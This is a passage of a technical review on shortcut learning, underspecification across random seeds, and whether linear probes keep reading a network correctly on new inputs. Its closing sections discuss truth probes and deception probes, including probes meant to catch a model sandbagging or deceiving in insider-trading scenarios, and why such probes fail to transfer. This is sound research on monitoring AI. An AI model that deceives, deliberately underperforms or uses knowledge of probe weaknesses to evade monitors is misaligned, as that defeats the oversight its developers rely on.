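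On Waterbirds, the pretrained ResNet-18 had an error of 2.1% after training on clean data and 18.2% after training on skewed data. By these figures, replacing the skewed model's last layer with one trained on clean data would reduce its error to about 7%. When the same architecture was trained from scratch, the errors were 7.1% and 36.7%, and a last layer trained on clean data would reduce the latter to about 17%. Pretraining explains part of the optimistic result, but even without it the last layer accounts for most of the added error.

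### A proof that a shortcut can suppress the intended feature

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a case in which the core feature never gets established. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label $y=-x_1x_2$ is the XOR of the first two numbers, so it is $+1$ when they differ and $-1$ when they match. The third number is the shortcut, which equals $y$ with probability $1-\lambda$ and $-y$ with probability $\lambda$. The other numbers are random.

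The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and both layers learn by ordinary gradient descent on batches of fresh examples. Earlier work had shown that, without a shortcut, such a network learns XOR in roughly $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The theorem assumes small initial weights, large enough batches and a $\lambda$ much smaller than $1/\log d$. After about the same number of steps, with probability at least $1-d^{-C}$ for some large constant $C$,

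$$\text{accuracy on matched examples}\ge 1-d^{-C},\qquad \text{accuracy on mismatched examples}\le d^{-C}.$$

For large $d$, the network gets nearly every matched example right and nearly every mismatched one wrong, just as if it read only $x_3$.

The network learns the shortcut first because it is useful by itself. The average of $yx_3$ is $1-2\lambda$, which is close to 1, so the shortcut gets a strong gradient from the start. The averages of $yx_1$ and $yx_2$ are both zero, because neither predicts the label until a neuron combines them. Both features then grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with $d$.

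Later, the shortcut hinders the learning of XOR through gradient starvation. The network is already confident about the matched examples, so they produce little learning signal. The mismatched examples still produce a strong signal, but there are too few of them to have much effect. The weights in the XOR direction end up only slightly larger than they were at the start.

The outcome changes if mismatched examples stay reasonably common. If $\lambda=0.1$, the shortcut's weight stops growing when the network's margin on matched examples reaches $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\approx2.2$. At that point, the learning signal is 0.1 from each matched example and 0.9 from each mismatched one. Weighted by each group's share of the data, both signals come to 0.09. Their effects on the shortcut's weight are opposite and cancel, but both push the network towards XOR.

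In a simplified model of a single neuron, the XOR feature then grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

This is about 0.40 for $\lambda=0.1$, 0.09 for $\lambda=0.01$ and 0.014 for $\lambda=0.001$. So whether the core feature is present may depend on how long training lasts as well as on the data. The theorem covers only a limited number of steps and doesn't rule out the network learning XOR later.

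Simulations with larger $\lambda$ were consistent with this. The networks eventually learned XOR, with some neurons specialising in XOR and others in the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that deep feature reweighting works by training a new last layer that gives more weight to the XOR neurons. Under the theorem's conditions, the network has no XOR neurons for the new layer to use.

The proof concerns one artificial task and a shallow network, so we can't use it to determine how rare mismatched photographs must be before a large image model loses a feature. But it is consistent with experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Hermann and Lampinen, in which some networks represented a complex feature poorly when a much simpler one predicted the label.

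### What do the repairs assume?

The main methods against spurious correlations make different assumptions about what ordinary training leaves in the representation.

Group-robust training, usually called Group DRO, trains the network to reduce its loss on whichever group has the highest loss. It can change every layer, so the network doesn't need to represent the core feature beforehand, but every training example needs a group label.

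Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second network that gives these examples more weight. This assumes that the first network learns the shortcut before the core feature, so that its mistakes are mostly mismatched examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that the spurious feature is learned faster early on if $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$, where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ is how often the spurious feature matches the label. If it matches 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar add that the first training run can also be too short, because before the network has learned the shortcut, its mistakes are a poor guide to which examples are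 mismatched.

Invariant risk minimisation trains a network on data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and pushes it to extract only features that predict the label in the same way in all of them. This requires the shortcut's reliability to differ between the environments.

| Method | What has to be true of the representation | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | nothing in advance | group labels for the training data |
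| Just Train Twice | the first network has learned the shortcut but not yet the core feature | usually group labels for tuning |
| Invariant risk minimisation | nothing in advance, but the network must be able to learn a feature that is stable across environments | data from environments in which the shortcut differs |
| Last-layer retraining | the core feature is already present and a linear layer can separate it from the shortcut | a small set with balanced groups |

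On the original benchmarks, retraining the full network had no clear advantage over retraining only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 92.9% with a new last layer, 91.4% with Group DRO and 86.7% with Just Train Twice. They also cite later work by Izmailov and others, who found that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from Group DRO.

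Those benchmarks make repair easier by providing plenty of mismatched examples for tuning. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five repairs on image tasks with little data and a very strong spurious correlation, which was also present in the validation data. Methods that use explanations of a network's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images to change the network's answer and adds them to the training data. Bender helped develop this method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The study did not test Just Train Twice or invariant risk minimisation.

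Delzer and Bender also describe two practical obstacles. Most of the methods need group labels, which people often can't provide, and an automatic tool had trouble inferring them when the mismatched groups were very small. Developers also can't reliably tell which settings work best when they have only a handful of mismatched validation examples.

Without group labels, a method meant to correct a shortcut can lower worst-group accuracy. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, compared 24 existing methods with one of their own. On records of heart patients, ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. Invariant risk minimisation had 89.9%, and Just Train Twice also did substantially worse than ordinary training. They also prove that there is always some group for which, if the labels omit it, Group DRO either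 has no advantage over ordinary training or can return a network that does worse on that group.

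## Can runs with equal test scores rely on different shortcuts?

Whether a network learns a shortcut, and how strongly it relies on it, can depend on the random seed alone. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found this in image recognition, medicine and language processing (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

They start from a network's risk, which is its expected loss on new examples from the training distribution $P$:

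$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Here $f$ is the trained network and $\ell$ is the loss. Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of networks that the recipe could return and that have nearly the lowest possible risk. If this set contains many different networks, the recipe is underspecified. An i.i.d. test only estimates $R_P$, so the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ score about the same on it. Arbitrary details such as the seed determine which one a developer gets.

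The same thing happens in much simpler models. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which people stay infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ fits the early data as well as $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, compared with about 5% with the second. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting guess.

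### Why look at variation instead of the average?

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two causes of failure on new data. In a structural failure, a network needs the shortcut to get the best i.i.d. score. For example, in one set of photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged to be cancerous, perhaps using information that the photographs don't show. A classifier trained on these photographs does best if it uses the ink, but the ink won't be there if someone runs the classifier before a doctor has examined the lesion. In an underspecified failure, a network could score just as well without the shortcut, but nothing in the training recipe ensures that it produces that network.

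Retraining with different seeds helps to distinguish a shortcut that the data force networks to use from one of several rules that score equally well. In the first case, every run should learn the shortcut and fail in the same way. In the second, runs with equal i.i.d. scores may perform differently on other data. This is why D'Amour and colleagues look for variation between seeds and don't count a uniform drop in accuracy as evidence of underspecification.

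A lack of variation between runs is weaker evidence, because a training recipe can lead to the easiest rule every time even when several good rules are available. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with digits and photographs, all four kinds of network relied on the digit, although the photograph predicted the label just as well. Training with different seeds therefore reveals only part of $\mathcal{F}^*$.

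Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, explored more of this set by training several networks together and penalising them for relying on the same features. A network's input gradient $\nabla_x f$ shows how its output changes with each part of the input. The penalty for each pair of networks is the squared cosine between their gradients, which is zero when the networks are sensitive to unrelated changes. In one example, three networks gave identical answers to most training and validation questions about photographs but relied on different parts of the pictures. Teney and colleagues conclude that i.i.d. scores can't be used to choose a network for o.o.d. use without further assumptions.

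### Stress tests

To find out how the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ differ, D'Amour and colleagues use stress tests, which check for a particular behaviour that the i.i.d. test doesn't cover. They use three kinds:

| Kind of stress test | What the tester does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | scores each group in the ordinary test set separately | accuracy of a skin-condition classifier for each skin type |
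| Shifted | scores examples that differ from the training data in a known way | diagnosis from retinal photographs taken with a new type of camera |
| Contrastive | changes one thing in an input and compares the outputs | whether "a doctor is walking" is closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking" |

They then train the same network several times and check whether the stress-test scores vary more than the i.i.d. scores. They also check whether the i.i.d. scores predict the stress-test scores, and whether the differences are systematic or noise from a small test.

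In one experiment, researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger set of images. The table shows the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
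|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, and accuracy on one corruption didn't reliably predict accuracy on another. Still, every ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated images. Accuracy fell by 56 points on average, much more than it differed between seeds, so choosing the best seed would have recovered only a little of the loss.

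### Word overlap and gender stereotypes

The image experiment shows that the runs behave differently, but it doesn't identify the rules they follow. Two early studies of BERT come closer to identifying such rules because they tested for particular shortcuts.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the last layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the i.i.d. test, and pairs of runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of its questions on average.

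McCoy and colleagues then evaluated the runs on HANS, the test of misleading word overlap that Ding and colleagues also used. Accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% in the most variable category, where word overlap is misleading, and from 0% to 66% on pairs that only swap subject and object. A run that always predicts that the second sentence follows when the words overlap would score 0% on these pairs, and guessing would score 50%, so even the best runs had only partly learned the intended rule. The runs were reasonably consistent in the other five categories.

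McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. They conjecture that the runs would vary even more if pretraining were also repeated.

D'Amour and colleagues did repeat it. They pretrained BERT with five seeds and fine-tuned each of the five networks 20 times for each task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For each of a list of professions, they compared the ratings in the contrastive test above:

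$$\text{sim}(\text{woman},\text{profession})-\text{sim}(\text{man},\text{profession})$$

A network that doesn't associate a profession with a gender should give a difference near zero. Across the 100 runs, the correlation between these differences and the share of women in each profession in US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the runs were about equally good at the task. In a second task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5% while the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

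In both tasks, runs that shared a pretraining seed were more alike. Based on the published statistics, the pretraining seed seems to account for roughly 30% of the variance in the first task and 26% in the second, though five seeds are too few for a precise estimate. Fine-tuning a published model therefore carries over some of the chance effects of its pretraining. Better runs relied on stereotypes about as much as worse ones, so a network doesn't need the shortcut to do well.

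### A speech model in 2026

These BERT models are small by today's standards, but *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) found the same pattern in a model with about 2 billion parameters. The study fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, each with a different seed. Every run began with the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and which neurons dropout switched off.

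The six runs' word error rates, roughly the percentage of words the model gets wrong, differed by at most 0.04 points on new audiobook recordings. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. The run that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. In a version with 8 billion parameters, three seeds differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

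Ginjala and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the model works equally well for different groups of speakers. If $w_g$ is the error rate for group $g$ and $W$ the overall error rate, their main measure of inequality is

$$\text{gap}=\frac{\max_g w_g-\min_g w_g}{W}$$

To judge how much the seed matters, they compared it with a deliberate design choice, namely how strongly the model compresses the sound before transcribing it. They trained nine models, one for each combination of three seeds and three levels of compression, and calculated how much of the variation in the gap went with each:

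| Groups compared | Share explained by the seed | Share explained by compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| Accent | 91.0% | 1.1% |
| Gender | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Age | 4.9% | 90.8% |

So the seed dominates for some groups and hardly matters for others. Before seeing any results, Ginjala and colleagues chose the ethnicity gap as their main measure and decided to keep it only if the seed's effect was at least 1.5 times that of compression. That condition makes the 85.3% less impressive. The shares also come from only nine models, one for each combination.

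The contrast between audiobooks and Common Voice doesn't depend on this choice. Common Voice is also harder, however. On a harder set of audiobook recordings, the standard deviation between seeds was 4.7% of the average error rate, compared with 1.1% on the easier set and 18.6% on Common Voice. This suggests that difficulty explains part of the increase and the change of domain explains more.

With dropout turned off, 78% of the seed's effect on the ethnicity gap remained, so the order of the recordings is probably the main cause. Small random differences in hardware calculations could also contribute.

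Adding more varied training data reduced the seed's effect. Ginjala and colleagues compared the spread due to the seed with the spread due to compression on 30 combinations of speaker groups and fairness measures. With 460 hours of clear audiobook speech, the seed's spread was larger on 23 of the 30. After they added 500 hours of more varied recordings, it was larger on only 6. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech increased the seed's effect by 37%. Training for three passes through the data instead of one didn't reduce the effect either. An experiment meant to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity was inconclusive.

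The study shows that the random seed affects how well the model performs on new speakers, but it does not show which features of the sound each run relies on. It is therefore strong evidence of underspecification but only indirect evidence of different shortcuts.

### Is variation between runs harmless?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the variation in ordinary test scores between runs comes from which examples happen to be in the test set. Jordan called this variation harmless in the title of an earlier version, *Calibrated Chaos*, but not in the current title.

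Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. To find out whether the higher-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

This is what we would expect if a run's mistakes on different images were independent, like flips of differently weighted coins. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of runs gets image $i$ wrong, the variance of the test error over $n$ images would be

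$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Jordan estimates from the small excess that the runs' accuracy would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

Jordan also explains why some variation on a finite test is unavoidable. The explanation assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that if 30% of runs call certain images cats, about 30% of those images really are cats. Suppose there are only two classes, and a share $q$ of runs calls an image a cat. The image is a cat with probability $q$, in which case $1-q$ of the runs are wrong. Otherwise, $q$ of them are wrong. The expected error is therefore $2q(1-q)$, while the variance of a single run's error on that image is $q(1-q)$, exactly half as much. If the runs are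 about equally good overall, it follows that

$$\text{variance of the test error}\approx\frac{\text{average error}}{2n}$$

With an average error of 5% and 10,000 test images, the standard deviation is about 0.16 points. The formula closely matched the results of 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10.

But Jordan also found that true accuracy varies more between runs under distribution shift. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, its estimated standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Accuracy also varied much more on two other shifted test sets than on the ordinary one. Jordan doesn't know why. Fine-tuning runs can vary widely even without a shift. A large BERT model had a standard deviation of 2.08 points on a small language task, compared with 0.21 for a smaller BERT.

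The argument does explain why i.i.d. scores like McCoy and colleagues' vary a little, and it is a good reason to distrust differences on small subgroups. For example, when D'Amour and colleagues tested a skin-condition classifier, accuracy on one skin type varied noticeably between ten runs, but chance could easily have produced the variation ($p=0.29$).

Chance errors on individual examples don't explain the large out-of-distribution differences. If mistakes were independent, the standard deviation between runs on a test of 1,000 examples could be at most 1.6 points. On McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences, it was 17 points. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, their estimate of inequality for a single run became nine times as precise, but the spread between seeds barely changed.

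In one respect, Jordan's result supports D'Amour and colleagues. If the runs really are equally good on the training distribution, even a very large i.i.d. test set couldn't identify the ones that will do well on other distributions.

### Do the differences come from the representation?

These results all concern behaviour. Separately trained networks also differ internally, as an earlier section showed, but few studies have traced a difference in behaviour to a particular difference in representation.

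*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) examined McCoy and colleagues' task by measuring the loss along straight lines between the weights of fine-tuned models. The loss stayed low between some pairs of models and rose sharply between others, which sorted the models into clusters that behaved differently. One cluster largely ignored word order, while another used rules based on syntax.

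Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers in which the models diverge. They took the ten models that did best and the ten that did worst on the word-overlap category, then stitched the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. They needed no connecting layer, because models fine-tuned from the same network don't seem to differ by a reordering of neurons. On i.i.d. sentences, joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy. Joining models from different groups also reduced it little when the join was in the first three-quarters of the layers, but reduced it substantially when the join was later. The groups also diverged in the later layers when compared using CKA.

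The difference is therefore visible inside the models even on sentences that both groups classify equally well. However, Brown and colleagues had already sorted the models using HANS and compared only the extremes. They didn't show that someone without an out-of-distribution test could have found the two groups.

An internal difference can also predict behaviour without causing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Each training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting. The string "))((" reveals which rule a model uses, because it has equal numbers of each bracket but is wrongly nested.

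All 270 models scored at least 99% on i.i.d. data. On strings like "))((", most models followed one of the two rules fairly consistently, and a few judged by the first bracket alone. A model's seed, depth and weight decay strength all influenced which rule it learned.

Li and colleagues then examined the models' attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that determine which earlier symbols the model uses. In some models, a head distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from other positions. Models with a head that did this on i.i.d. data were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. But when they forced all heads to attend equally to every symbol, models with one kind of head followed the rule less well, while models with another kind followed it better. The second kind of head was a sign that the model had learned the rule, even though it interfered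 with applying it.

The best evidence of a causal link comes from Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026). They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without showing the models the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the o.o.d. test mixed the two regions.

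The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their o.o.d. accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. On new i.i.d. questions, the median accuracy was 89%, and many models that did well there failed the o.o.d. test. To find out whether the representation was responsible, Yang and Park changed it directly:

- In a separate version of the experiment, they added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations. O.o.d. accuracy rose from 17% to 90%. Adding shuffled coordinates left it at 17%.
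- They trained two poor models to match a good model's activations at layer 5, using the loss $\lVert h_5(x;\theta)-h_5(x;\theta_{\text{good}})\rVert^2$, and kept this loss during fine-tuning. The poor models' o.o.d. accuracy rose to 28% and 27%.
- They trained the same poor models to imitate the good model's outputs instead. O.o.d. accuracy stayed at about 7%.

The models' most likely next token matched the good model's 81% of the time before they imitated its outputs and only 83% to 84% afterwards, so a closer imitation might have transferred more. But when Yang and Park repeated the activation transfer with 274 different source models, better sources generally produced better recipients, with a correlation of 0.70.

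They found a similar effect in two small Pythia language models. The task was to combine two facts that the model had learned separately, such as the city where a person lives and the country that city is in. Copying a deep layer's representation from a good seed raised the worst 160-million-parameter model's accuracy from 22% to 40%. A control that only kept the model close to its original representation reached 26%. Copying an early layer had no such benefit.

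These experiments show that a representation formed in pretraining can determine how well a model generalises later, but not what makes a representation good. Yang and Park found that simple geometric summaries barely predicted out-of-distribution accuracy, and a probe of the pretrained models missed most of the good ones.

### What should developers do?

A developer needs more than one run to recommend a training recipe. Only 15 of Yang and Park's 278 models reached 30% out-of-distribution accuracy. At that rate, someone who trained five models would have about a 24% chance of getting at least one that reached 30%. Choosing by pretraining loss wouldn't have helped much, because the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the 15.

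Developers can use a stress test to choose between seeds, but they should confirm the choice on fresh examples, since the best seed may have scored well by chance. They also need a separate stress test for each behaviour they care about, because among D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models, performance on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of performance on another.

Error bars should include the variation between seeds. If single runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, and 95% of such differences are smaller than about $2.77\sigma$. For Ginjala and colleagues' ethnicity gap, this threshold is 0.30, so a smaller difference between two speech systems, each trained once, could easily be due to the seed. The usual error bars reflect only the choice of test recordings and can be much too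 narrow. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the error rates from the six seeds spanned 4.68 points, while the usual 95% interval for one run was 1.76 points wide.

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, apply the same idea to claims that one medical imaging method beats another. They add the seed variances of both methods, $\delta_A^2$ and $\delta_B^2$, to the usual sampling variance:

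$$SE^2=SE_{\text{sampling}}^2+\delta_A^2+\delta_B^2$$

A larger test set shrinks only the sampling term. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the standard error can't fall below 1.4 points, so a 1-point advantage has about a 24% chance of favoring the worse method even with unlimited test data. Averaging five runs of each method would reduce that chance to about 6%.

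Sanchez and colleagues took their 1-point estimate of $\delta$ from studies with fewer than 200 test cases each, and they acknowledge that it may be too high for large test sets. Jordan's argument implies that some of the variation in those studies is sampling noise, which the formula's other term already includes. A better estimate of $\delta$ would subtract the variation expected from independent mistakes, as Jordan does.

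Many developers can't afford to pretrain a large model several times, but they can fine-tune one pretrained model with several seeds and stress-test the exact network they plan to release. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a stress-test result applies only to the network tested, not to others trained the same way.

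## Do probes still read a fixed network correctly when its inputs change?

A probe can fail when the network's inputs change, even if its weights stay fixed, for example when users send longer prompts or write in another language.

A probe can fail on new inputs for two reasons. The network may encode the property differently for those inputs, so that a direction that used to track it no longer does. Or the probe may have been reading a spurious feature all along, one that correlated with the property in the probe's training data. Because a probe has its own training data, it can learn a shortcut even if the network uses none.

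### A worked example

Let $y$ be the property we want to read, such as whether a statement is true, and let $c$ be some other feature. Both are either $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose the activation is

$$h = y\,a + c\,b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal directions of lengths 1 and 2. In the probe's training data, $y$ is $+1$ half the time, and $c$ equals $y$ in 90% of cases.

The simplest linear probe is the difference-of-means probe. Its direction $w$ is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Among examples with $y=1$, the average of $c$ is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, so the average activation is $a+0.8b$. Among those with $y=-1$, it is $-a-0.8b$. The probe's direction is therefore $w=2a+1.6b$, and since $a\cdot a=1$ and $b\cdot b=4$, its score is

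$$w\cdot h = 2y+6.4c = 2\,(y+3.2c)$$

This score always has the same sign as $c$, so the probe is right 90% of the time on data like its training data and 50% of the time once $c$ is independent of $y$. A probe that used only the direction $a$ would predict $y$ perfectly in both cases.

The result depends on the fitting method. Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights, trained long enough, would end up with $a$, because $c$ and $y$ differ in 10% of the examples. A strong penalty moves it back towards the difference of means. If $c$ equals $y$ in every training example, both methods give a score proportional to $y+4c$, and the probe again reads $c$.

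To find out why a probe failed, a researcher can fit a second probe to labelled examples of the new inputs and try it on the old inputs too. The table shows the accuracies to expect in the example. In the last three rows, the old probe had correctly found $a$.

| What differs for the new inputs | Old probe, new inputs | New probe, new inputs | New probe, old inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c$ no longer goes with $y$ | 50% | 100% | 100% |
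| $y$ lies along another direction, orthogonal to $a$ and $b$ | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| $y$ lies along $a$ with the opposite sign | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| the activation no longer contains $y$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Refitting a probe on the new inputs shows only whether the information is still there. If the new probe also works on the old inputs, the network probably encodes the property in the same way for both, and the problem was with the old probe. Failure on the old inputs is harder to interpret, because the new probe may rely on a spurious feature of the new data.

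### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) trained probes on activations from LLaMA 30B, an early open-weight model from Meta, to tell true statements from false ones on topics such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer, on scientific facts, a topic they hadn't seen. They were right only 37% to 41% of the time on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

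A probe that read nothing relevant would score about 50%. These probes did clearly worse, so they must have read something that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that this could be "close association". When a city and a country are closely associated, as Beijing and China are, a statement that the city is in the country is usually true and its negation is usually false. A sentence's probability as text follows a similar pattern. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the correlation between a statement's probability and its truth was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

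In the worked example, let $c$ be close association, so that $c=y$ in plain statements and $c=-y$ in negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements gives a score of $y+4c$. On negated statements this is $-3y$, which always has the wrong sign. If half the training statements are negated, $c$ averages zero whether $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so the difference of means is $2a$ and the probe is always right.

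Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites made probes more accurate. Adding "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y" improved accuracy even on datasets that look nothing like either. In the two larger models they tested, probes trained on these comparisons were more than 95% accurate at judging whether a Spanish word has a given English meaning.

Levinstein and Herrmann had also tried adding negated statements to the training data, but this raised accuracy on negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. They added 550 negated statements to about 16,000 plain ones. The toy probe trained on such a mix would still score about $y+3.7c$, so this result doesn't show that the model lacks a direction for truth.

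The example also accounts for a pattern that Marks and Tegmark saw when they plotted the activations. The axis that separates true from false is $a+b$ for plain statements and $a-b$ for negated ones. The cosine between these two axes is

$$\frac{\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

The cosine similarity between the two axes is negative if association is the stronger feature, zero if association and truth are equally strong, and close to 1 if truth is much stronger. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the axes for cities and negated cities pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were at right angles in the middle layers, and lined up in later layers. The axes for "larger than" and "smaller than" pointed in opposite directions in this model but lined up in the 70-billion-parameter model. Later layers and larger models may therefore represent truth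 more strongly relative to simpler features.

Refitting the probe seems to support this account. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained and tested new probes on negated statements, and found that a non-linear probe did as well on these as on the originals. They conclude that the trained probe caused the earlier failures. But when every statement is negated, association predicts falsehood as reliably as it predicts truth in plain statements, so the new probe could have used association with the sign reversed. Testing the new probe on plain statements would have checked this.

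Another method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It gives a probe pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and asks only that the two outputs, $p^+$ and $p^-$, add up to about 1 and aren't both near 0.5:

$$L=(1-p^+-p^-)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

A probe has a loss of zero if it outputs 1 for every sentence without a "not" and 0 for every sentence with one. Levinstein and Herrmann's probe did almost exactly this at the last layer, where its average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%.

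More varied training data can rule out the possibility that a probe is reading association or negation instead of truth. But Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probe could still be reading "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Researchers can only label statements whose truth they know, and these tend to be commonly believed or easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief.

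### Deception probes

A truth probe classifies statements as true or false, whereas a deception probe is supposed to detect when the model is misleading someone. Deception probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-play scenarios, using a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on three other deception datasets. Its AUROC was 0.71 and 0.87 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.61 on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes fitted to each new dataset reached 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87, so the layer did contain the information needed to detect deception.

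They then looked for a probe that could be trained on the role-play data and still work elsewhere. They found the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations, the directions along which those activations varied most, and searched for a small subset that transferred well. They used labels from the new dataset to choose the components, but they fitted the probe's weights only on the role-play data and ran the final test on new examples not used in the search. Restricting the probe to these components is like deleting $b$ before fitting the probe in the worked example.

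| Probe | Insider trading, harder set | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play data, all directions | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Role-play data, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Role-play data, best components found with new labels | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Fitted to the new dataset | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A probe using about 15 components nearly matched one fitted to the new data, so the same weights on those components separate honest from deceptive answers in both settings. This is good evidence that the first probe had learned features specific to the role-play data, and that the encoding of deception had not changed.

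In practice, nobody has labels for a shift they haven't seen yet. For the second row of the table, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and asked it how well the contrast would generalise. Choosing components by its answers closed 78% of the gap to the best subset on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most didn't help. The study covers only one model and one training set.

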